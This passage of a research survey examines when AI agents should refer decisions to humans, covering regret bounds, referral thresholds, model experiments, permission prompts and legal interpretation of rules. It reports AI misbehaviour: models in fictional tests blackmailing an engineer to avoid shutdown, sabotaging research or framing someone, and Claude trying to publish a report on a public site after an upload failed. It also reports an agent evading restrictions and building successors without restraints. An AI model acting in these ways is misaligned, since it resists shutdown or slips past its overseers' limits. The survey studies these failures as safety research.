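(*dL*/σ) × *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) × log *T*

and the expected number of questions is at most:

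*T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) × ((*d*/σ) × log *T* + *D*^*n*)

With one feature, the regret falls roughly as *T*^(−1/3) and the share of questions as *T*^(−1/6). (σ has no effect when the Littlestone dimension is finite.) Total risk falls as service gets longer because the agent chooses its distance limit based on the planned length of service, so an agent that expects to serve longer is stricter from the first day.

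A simpler algorithm for one feature has bounds without hidden constants. It divides the range into sections, asks once in each, and repeats that answer there. When a section has seen enough cases, the agent splits it in half and asks again where it has no answer. For the dose example, with *L* = 1 and *T*^0.75 sections at the start, the bounds are 5 × *T*^0.75 questions and a regret of 4 ÷ √*T*:

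| Steps | Questions, at most | Share of steps | Added risk of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 158,000 | 16% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 100 million | 5 million | 5% | 0.04 percentage points |
| 10 billion | 158 million | 1.6% | 0.004 percentage points |

At one decision a minute, 100 million steps take about 190 years. An expert who answers 1,250 questions a year would need 4,000 years to answer 5 million. Starting with *T*^0.6 sections would lower the maximum to about 315,000 questions, but the added risk could then reach 10 percentage points. The figures for questions and added risk are upper limits, and a real agent might do better. But they apply to about the easiest problem there is, with a single number and a single cut-off.

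### Mistakes that change later situations

The 2024 model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. It therefore misses harm that matters when an agent works for a long time, because the agent's mistake can lead to situations the mentor would never have reached. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues compares the agent and the mentor each on its own path, with no resets and no guarantee that the agent can return from a bad state.

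An agent cannot solve this problem by experiment. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent gets one guess, but a mentor can demonstrate the right action.

The proof splits the agent's shortfall in reward into two parts: how much worse its situations are than the mentor's, and how much worse it acts in them. An algorithm that makes the total risk of catastrophe small enough limits both. In the final theorem, the total shortfall and the number of questions both grow roughly as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), so the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

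Requests for help may become less frequent extremely slowly. By this bound, the agent must run 2^(2*n*+2) times as long to halve the share of cases in which it asks, where *n* is the number of features. That is 16 times as long with one feature, but about 4 million times as long with ten. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as barely sublinear when *n* is large. They suggest that starting with a set of worked examples could help a great deal, since their agent knows nothing at first. They also note that the algorithm needs a perfect measure of distance, which they compare to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, a problem they call major and open.

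### When the world or the mentor changes

Both papers assume that the mentor's policy never changes and that the agent knows a class of policies containing it. Neither assumption is likely to hold over centuries. Doctors retire, laws change, and people come to disapprove of things their grandparents accepted. A class of policies that engineers chose at the start may not include any policy that later mentors would want.

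A change in doctors' judgment is especially hard for the algorithm to detect. Suppose new research shows that the high dose slowly damages the kidneys, and doctors raise the cut-off from 70 to 80 kilograms. A 75-kilogram patient still resembles many past patients who received the high dose, so step 4 does not flag the case. Only the random questions in step 2 can reveal the change, and the algorithm asks them less often the longer it is expected to run. Even when they do reveal it, the weights reflect years of old answers, which the first few new ones will not outweigh.

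*Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies how well a learner can follow a changing rule. The paper limits the share of cases on which the rule's answer may change at each step. For rules that separate two groups of cases with a straight line, a learner can guarantee that mistakes become rare only if the sum of these limits grows more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average limit approaches zero. In the proof, a coin toss at each step decides whether the rule changes. The learner cannot know the result before it answers, even if it has seen the right answer to every earlier case.

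If the rule keeps changing at a steady rate Δ, the error rate stays above zero in the worst case. As in the 99.9% example, even a small constant risk per step eventually drives an agent's chance of staying safe toward zero. Hanneke and colleagues give an algorithm that, in *d* dimensions, keeps both its error rate and its share of label requests at roughly √(Δ*d*), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the rule changes four times as fast, the agent asks about twice as often. They do not prove that an agent needs to ask this often, but one that asks less and less about a changing rule will rely on older and older answers.

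Another of their algorithms deals with outdated precedents. It uses the longest run of recent cases that a single rule fits well, and ignores everything earlier. It works without being given the speed of change in advance.

Recent work also allows the experts to change. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let experts come and go and become more or less reliable, as tired clinicians might. At each step the system either answers or passes the case to an available expert, and it learns only whether that choice was right. Over *T* steps, its total regret grows no faster than about *T*^(2/3), so its average regret per step approaches zero. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) treats data that switch between hidden regimes. Both papers measure success by total loss, so many good decisions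 can offset one terrible one. Dang and colleagues also assume one consistent source of truth, since otherwise nobody could tell which expert was reliable. That assumption fails if human values change and the mentors' new answers replace the old standard.

An AI system may never be able to stop asking for help entirely, even in a stable world. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that can pass cases to busy human experts. It proves that any efficient learner must keep collecting expert answers, even at confidence levels where the best policy would always accept the model's answer. Otherwise the learner could not rule out that deferring would have been better. The number of expert answers it needs is proportional to log *T*, where *T* is the number of steps. This is a light burden, since going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles log *T*.

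An agent must also remain willing to learn from the answers it gets. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that deployed agents will encounter new laws, institutions and moral constraints, and that an agent that can modify itself may change how much weight it gives to correction. The paper does not prove this, but the theorems do not address the risk because they assume the learning algorithm is fixed in advance.

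### Novelty as a short description

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that uses neither the distance measure nor the fixed policy class. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe, including ones that change over time, and gives simpler ones more weight. Its mentors may take the whole history into account, so their behaviour can change too.

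The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it treat rewards as low as −*B*, a large negative number, as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's estimate of its future reward falls to −1 or below. With *B* = 1,000, a 0.2% chance of getting −*B* forever is enough to trigger this handover. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times so that it can learn from what the mentor does, and these random handovers become rarer over time.

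The method also answers the gatekeeper's problem that every case is new in some respect. A moment counts as novel if a short computer program, reading the history, would stop exactly there. "The first patient under one year old" is a short enough description for such a program. Picking out one ordinary adult among millions usually takes a long description, so few patients count as novel even though each differs from all the others.

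Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy will never be the first to cause an event *E*, such as a particular kind of disaster, if:

*B* ≥ 2^(*K*+*C*)

Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises *E*, and *C* is a constant. The share of time that a mentor is in control approaches zero, and the expected number of safety takeovers is finite even if the system runs forever.

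The bound on safety takeovers is finite, but it grows in proportion to *B* and can be enormous. Recognising an event that takes 100 bits to describe, about a dozen typed characters, requires a *B* of at least about 10³⁰, so the bound gives no useful limit for any realistic period of service. The result also requires that the true environment be among those the agent considers, and that the mentors never cause the disaster themselves. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may never achieve something valuable that its mentors could not. It might also build a successor without these restraints.

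### When nobody answers

All the positive results so far assume that the agent has someone to ask. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but can be arbitrarily harmful. The results of acting change gradually as situations become less familiar. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, a cautious agent can explore close to what it knows, and its average regret approaches zero.

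An AI system cannot ask for less and less help and stay safe if every situation is far from anything familiar. Liaw and Plaut compare a world in which acting always earns 1 with one in which acting is disastrous. The agent cannot tell them apart without acting, and a single attempt in the second world may be ruinous. If it always abstains, it loses every benefit in the first. No algorithm can make the average regret approach zero in both worlds.

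The model also assumes that abstaining is safe, which is untrue when waiting causes harm, as with the child who needed a blood transfusion by morning.

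## How well do present AI systems judge when to refer a decision?

The hospital agent in Plaut and colleagues' theorems asks for help when no recorded patient is similar enough to the current one. Language models that work as agents, for example by writing software or paying bills, have no such measure of similarity. They have to judge how likely they are to be right, and whether that is likely enough depends on the consequences of acting and of asking for help.

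### The referral threshold

Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a referral, which is mostly somebody's time. Suppose for now that whoever answers is always right. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*, and referring costs *R*. The agent should act if (1 − *p*) × *E* is no more than *R*, which means:

*p* ≥ 1 − *R* ÷ *E*

If an error costs four times as much as a referral, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. If an error costs 20 times as much, the threshold is 95%. The gatekeeper who paid $20 for each call and lost $100 for each mistake was following the same rule, with a threshold of 80%.

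DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold minimises the expected cost, and that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises that cost. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points and applies the 75% threshold, it will act when its real chance is only 60%. Acting then has an average cost of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 referrals, compared with one for asking.

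The person or system that answers may also be wrong. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, allows for this by replacing the 1 in the formula with *q*, the chance that the adviser is right:

*p* ≥ *q* − *R* ÷ *E*

If an error is four times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 70% when the adviser is right 95% of the time, but 35% when the adviser is right 60% of the time. An adviser who is also new to the situation may be right less often, so by this formula an agent should refer some unprecedented questions less readily than familiar ones. The formula leaves out other reasons to refer, such as the parks department's stronger claim to decide how much quiet the public should give up.

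### Eight models and four ordinary decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight language models make this choice, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. None of the eight is among the strongest models available now. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the real people had done.

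Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a sentence about how well a simple rule predicted such cases, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then predicted the outcome. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or refer the case to a human.

All eight models tended to refer less as the stated accuracy rose, but they differed greatly in how much accuracy they required. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would refer half its cases. The last column below applies the threshold formula in reverse to show how serious an error would have to be to justify that behaviour.

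| Model | Accuracy at which it refers half its cases | Implied cost of an error, in referrals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite cost |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite cost |

A figure over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would refer more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. The prompts in this part of the experiment gave no costs, so none of the other thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini would adopt a very different referral policy, probably without knowing it. Size does not predict the direction of the change, since the larger Qwen model was the more cautious of its pair.

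DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated each model's confidence in its own accuracy by removing the sentence about accuracy and measuring how often the model still referred decisions. If a model referred as often as it had when told it was 90% accurate, they took 90% as its own estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. The method is indirect because it assumes that confidence alone drives referrals, and some models' referral rates rose and fell irregularly as the stated accuracy increased.

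Averages hid some of the errors in the models' estimates of their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. The models' estimates of their accuracy were also largely unrelated to how inclined they were to refer decisions. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate, 97%, but was still one of the two models most inclined to refer.

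### Teaching a model the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as a referral, and counted how often each made the choice that the 75% threshold requires. They also varied how much the models reasoned before answering.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
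| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The Qwen model improved much only when it was both given the cost figure and allowed to reason about it. Reasoning alone improved its predictions but also made it refer fewer decisions, so it acted too often.

Training worked better than prompting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by how many times worse an error was than a referral, and refer if the result was above 1. For example, with 91% accuracy and errors 20 times as bad as referrals, the result is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should refer. The trained model made only one error, in a case where acting and referring were equally good. The tests included film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

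Without the accuracy figure, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% score overstates its judgment. If one error counts as much as 50 referrals, the model should refer any case where its accuracy is below 98%, so a wrong guess of 80% still produces the right choice in most cases. When one error counted as much as four referrals, the made-up figures nearly always led the model to act, and its score fell to between 48% and 68%.

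No such figure exists for an unprecedented case. A bank can count how often its model was right about ordinary loan applications, but not about applications from a kind of business that did not exist last year. It could use the model's record on all loans or on loans to young firms, but each would give a different number. This is again the problem of choosing a level of description, and Posner's formula for interim relief has the same weakness. A model that has learned the threshold perfectly can still refer the wrong cases if it has to guess *p*.

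The experiment contained no truly new kind of case. The closest was an extra set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave to six of the models. The models referred between 68% and 100% of these dilemmas, whether or not they received an accuracy figure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju conclude that the models recognised questions with no objectively correct answer. But the models may simply have learned to be cautious about life-and-death dilemmas, which would not help with an unprecedented question that looks routine.

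### Handing over halfway

An agent may discover that a task is too hard for it only after starting. Shaikh models a junior AI system that updates its estimate of *p* as it works and can pass the task to a stronger system at any step. Waiting uses computing time but gives more evidence of whether the work is going well. In a simulation, a junior system that only compared handing over now with finishing alone handed over 62% of its tasks at the first step. A junior system that also counted the value of waiting handed over 40% in total, at lower cost and with more correct answers (96.0% against 93.4%).

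Shaikh also proves a limit on the loss that a bad estimate of *p* can cause. If the junior uses the threshold that compares handing over with finishing alone, the extra loss from its choices is at most the loss from an error times the average gap between its estimate and the true probability. The extra loss comes mainly from tasks on which the junior is confident and wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior handed over fewer tasks (37% instead of 47%) even though it needed more help.

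A small test on real models used 257 programming tasks. The junior model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62% alone, and the senior, with 7 billion, solved 81%. A statistical model estimated the junior's chance of success from its confidence in each word it wrote, and the junior handed over a task when that estimate fell below 50%. It handed over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through, and the pair solved 75%. Together they generated slightly fewer words than the junior would have alone, because the junior stopped early on attempts that seemed likely to fail.

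The senior model solved 81% of tasks overall, but only 54 of the 97 (56%) that the junior had failed. An agent that used 81% as *q* would therefore overestimate the benefit of referring its hardest problems. The test covered one pair of small models and one type of task, but human experts probably show the same pattern, since problems that are hard for the agent are often hard for them too.

### How often agents stop to ask

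Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, gives some idea of what happens outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns, a turn being one stretch of work between a user's messages, and had Claude classify why the agent had stopped. The most common reasons were:

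- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Nearly half of these stops, those for the first and third reasons, concern what the user wants. Hart's lawmakers had the same difficulty with the toy car, because they had never chosen between quiet and a child's pleasure. Even a skilled agent cannot look up a preference that its user has not formed. In another third of the stops, the agent lacks facts or access.

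The agent asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic concedes that the agent may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data also can't show which questions it should have asked but didn't, just as nobody can count the cases that national courts failed to refer to the European Court of Justice.

Users change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from referral towards something like appeal, letting the agent decide and stepping in when they object.

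That works only if a mistake can be undone. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude classified 0.8% as irreversible. An agent that asked before every irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer, would stop about once in 125 actions. But Claude classified each action without seeing what came before or after it, and several reversible steps can add up to irreversible harm.

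### People who approve everything

The threshold formula assumes that someone considers each referral carefully. Claude Code used to ask its users by default to approve each action, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of these requests. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the requests to approve a whole plan.

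An experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the experiment replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

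Each question therefore lowers the value of later ones. If an agent asks about everything new, its supervisor gets used to saying yes and approves dangerous requests as quickly as harmless ones. Users also turn the questions off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks disabled. Asking less often would help only partly, since even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands.

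In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check by a second AI system. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's working environment. In effect, it selects actions by their possible harm, as some aviation authorities do, and does not need to determine whether they are new. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

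The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that it had allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still lets 11% of the dangerous actions through.

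One incident at Anthropic shows an agent failing to refer a decision. When Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive as instructed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked this and prompted the user for a decision. Claude had treated the failed upload as a technical obstacle, but choosing another place for the report also meant deciding who was allowed to read it.

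### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The 2025 version told them to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI rewrote the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not explicitly address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

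*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the updated spec that warn against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users did not anticipate, where its abilities would help most. But a model that "privately decides" what a user really wants substitutes its judgment for theirs. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may mention that they could regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of their regret as a decision they have already made.

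According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model that finds something unclear, sensitive or expensive should state its assumption or ask, instead of silently deciding. Stating an assumption and carrying on resembles the Prussian rule for cases that no law covered, under which the judge decided and then reported the gap. Stating an assumption takes the user almost no time, and the user can correct the model if the action is reversible. Under the Spec, asking is preferable when money might be lost. In its example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying one with changed bank details.

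Every bill has a new date and number, which don't matter, but new bank details may mean that a thief is collecting the money. The example gives a better test than unfamiliarity, but only for known dangers. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

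Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Good character may guide a model where no rule fits, but users will probably find it harder to predict when the model will stop and ask. Anthropic also reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks.

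Sometimes a model should leave a task unfinished. The new Model Spec forbids a model to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so if every route to the goal is forbidden, the model has to stop. Anthropic's automated check never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and users who want them must run the command themselves or leave the mode that uses the check. After other blocks, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. This avoids many needless questions, but Claude must tell a safer route from a way around the restriction, and the public website was also an alternative route.

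## What happens when legal methods are applied to AI systems?

An agent has to work out what a restriction means before it can tell a safer route from a way around the restriction. Judges interpret rules every day, and several research groups want AI systems to use their methods. A few have tested parts of the idea.

### Principles, cases or both

Caputo argues that a language model is in much the same position as a judge. The judge extrapolates from past decisions and the model from its training data, and either source may leave several answers open. When that happens, the developer wants the model to choose among them by some further standard, much as Dworkin's Hercules picks the reading that shows the law in its best light.

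Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, supplies that standard as a list of written principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle drawn at random from the list. A model also judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and the developer uses those judgments as rewards in further training. Anthropic's researchers once replaced the list with a single principle, roughly "do what is good for humanity". It worked well for something so vague, but Caputo stresses the researchers' own warning that this leaves the AI to decide what the phrase means.

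Decided cases have the opposite weakness. They are specific, but the developer can't tell which similarities between them the model will rely on. Caputo therefore recommends combining cases with principles. People would choose principles, a model would write cases that test them, and people would decide those cases and explain why. Suppose one person chose fairness and another chose privacy, and both would stop a landlord's AI agent from reading a tenant's messages. This would be one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, and the model could treat it as settled in later cases. The model would also need higher-order principles for resolving conflicts, such as giving majority opinion less weight when basic rights are at stake. Caputo expects this approach to make a model's behaviour in new situations more predictable, and calls for experiments to find out which combination works.

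Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose a wider programme in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They want AI systems to obey the legal rules that would bind a human doing the same work, to use legal methods of interpretation where those rules don't give an answer, and to copy legal structures that govern trust between people. One such structure is agency law, which limits what an employee or other agent may do for a principal and sometimes requires the agent to ask for clarification.

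To illustrate interpretation, Kolt and colleagues describe an AI system instructed to "respect privacy". A user asks it to work out from public information who runs some anonymous social media accounts. Kolt and colleagues would have the system look at similar decided cases and ask what the instruction is for. This approach would probably protect people who took the trouble to hide their names, whereas a literal reader might answer that public information is not private.

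Kolt and colleagues call law a "lower bound" because it doesn't cover much that matters, and a system could obey every statute and still behave badly. One advantage of law for a system in service for decades is that legislatures and courts keep revising it. But they concede that law tends to react late to new technology, so it may help least in the newest situations.

### Do models read a rule in the same way?

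Anyone who governs a model by written rules needs to know how much the wording leaves open to interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 operated an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction. During an imagined epidemic lockdown, GPT-4 locked a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. When told that some time had passed, it released them on the grounds that confinement now did more harm than good.

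To measure the problem, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into rules for a chatbot's answers. Five open models then judged whether answers from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, obeyed each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. Such disagreement occurred in more than 85% of conversations for a rule about universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit.

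They expressed disagreement as entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters think an answer obeys the rule, then:

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion splits evenly. A four-to-one split among five models gives 0.72.

The first remedy was to tell the models how to interpret the rules. He and colleagues wrote 12 instructions based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. They tested these on 5,000 conversations with the five rules that had divided the panel most. For every rule, disagreement was at or near its highest without any instruction, but no single method suited all five. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule about benefiting humanity.

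The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. This time the researchers prompted a single model with each of the 12 instructions in turn to simulate 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers favoured those that reduced disagreement. They then tested the best versions on the same 5,000 conversations, which they had not used in the rewriting.

| Original duty | Revised duty | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
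|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
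| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large reductions, but the first three revisions probably achieved them partly by making the rules less demanding. A recipe for lentil soup does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether it satisfies the original rule. It clearly satisfies the revised rule, because it does not condone torture. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a neutral biography of a torturer might break the original rule and satisfy the revised one. The experiment also doesn't show that five different models would agree on the new wording, because all 12 interpreters were the same model.

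### Deciding by precedent

A developer can rewrite a rule only after noticing that people or models read it differently. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed building a stock of decided cases in advance. They began with 33 legal questions, many from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users asked what the company's legal strategy should be.

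In six workshops, twenty legal experts discussed which kinds of reply to the question would be appropriate: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer or a follow-up question. They also named facts that would affect their choice, such as whether children play the game and whether its advertisers collect data. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the question that changed one such fact at a time. Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful each reply would be.

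The experts' facts work like the factors in Horty's model, and the variants help show where a difference starts to matter. One possible reply is a question, so the collection can include precedents about when to ask. Caputo objects that experts who choose the factors shut out similarities that other people would consider important. Feng and colleagues described the process and gave examples, but did not test whether a model with such a collection behaves better.

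Chen and Zhang (2023) tested decisions by precedent in *Case Law Grounding*. Their method first finds past cases whose text resembles the new one. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or as inapplicable, which is a simple form of distinguishing, and the final decision follows the outcomes of the marked precedents. They compared this method with ordinary written guidelines on two tasks: deciding whether to remove comments from three Reddit communities, and rating the toxicity of posts as two demographic groups would.

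Binding precedents led to decisions that matched the groups' own judgments significantly better than guidelines did in four of the five groups. The gain was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people decided and 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did. When decision-makers looked at the precedents and then decided freely, no group showed a significant improvement over the guidelines.

Binding precedents work well for reproducing a community's settled preferences. They are riskier when a comment is unlike anything the community has seen, because the search still returns the nearest old cases, however different they are. Similar wording is also a crude measure of how alike two cases are, since "You should see a doctor" may be kind advice in one conversation and an insult in another.

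Little further work of this kind has been made public. In an essay first written in spring 2024, Caputo noted that nobody had yet trained a model on a case repository. In 2026, Kolt and colleagues still cited these two papers as their examples of the approach.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

Anthropic has trained models on a different sort of example. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional test scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4, measuring how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

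The researchers first trained the AI on about 10,000 invented dilemmas, much like the tests, in each of which the AI did the right thing. This cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they trained it on new answers to such dilemmas in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

In another set of training examples, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gave careful advice in line with Anthropic's constitution. This set did as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, though it contained only one twenty-eighth as much text. It also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test had not reduced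 misbehaviour in such audits, so it could have hidden the problem from the testers without fixing it.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19%. In other experiments, they trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

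The first two sets of dilemmas differ in a similar way to Horty's two models of precedent, in which a court's decision settles more later cases if the court gives its reason. An AI that sees thousands of unexplained refusals to sabotage a rival system may learn only to avoid sabotage in stories of that kind. If the reason is stated, the AI can tell what else the refusal should apply to.

A collection of precedents for AI systems should therefore include reasons as well as outcomes. Chen and Zhang left out the reasons to save work and asked only whether an old case applied. That may be enough for Reddit comments that resemble earlier ones, but deciding an unprecedented case requires the reasons too. Cases are still useful, since Kutasov and colleagues found that teaching principles together with examples of good behaviour seemed to work best.

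The evidence that reasons helped is strong on the original test and weaker beyond it. The advice examples also differed from the test-like ones in subject and setting, and in another experiment more varied training environments helped by themselves, so the audit result can't be credited to reasons alone. Blackmail is an easy moral question. The training taught Claude to act on a settled principle in an unfamiliar setting, much as a judge applies a clear rule to strange facts. The researchers did not test how Claude would fill a gap in the rules where thoughtful people disagree.

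### Where the comparison with courts fails

A judge's misreading of a statute usually affects one courtroom until other judges adopt it, but copies of a model can all make the same mistake on the same day. If they handle ten million requests a day and a misreading affects one in 10,000, it will cause 1,000 mistakes daily. Three matching answers from copies of one model also give little more information than one, just as matching rulings do when courts merely copy each other.

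A developer can correct every copy of an AI system at once, whereas a supreme court must wait for a suitable case. The developer can also put the same question to different models, as He and colleagues did, and treat disagreement as a sign that the rule is unclear. Different models are somewhat more independent than copies of one model, though they may share mistakes if they learned from similar text.

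But a mistake can be corrected only if somebody notices it. In court, the losing party has a reason to point it out, while He and colleagues observe that AI training has no equivalent of appellate review. If an agent identifies an anonymous account holder for a curious user, the user is satisfied, and the account holder may never learn of the decision and so be unable to contest it.

Kolt and colleagues propose independent monitoring after release and a system for reporting incidents. Reviewers could also check a random sample of decisions, which, unlike appeals, would catch mistakes that nobody has a motive to report. The Board of Veterans' Appeals tried random checks with no appreciable effect, but its programme was also supposed to produce a good accuracy rate, which discouraged reviewers from looking hard for errors.

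Kolt and colleagues warn that the reasons a model gives often fail to reflect what produced its answer, even when researchers can read the text in which the model works through the problem. Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes experiment suggested that the same may be true of judges. A model is easier to test than a judge, because researchers can give it the same case a thousand times with one irrelevant detail changed, but they will find only the biases they think to test for. Even when a written reason doesn't reflect what caused a decision, it lets a reviewer reject the decision if no rule could justify it.

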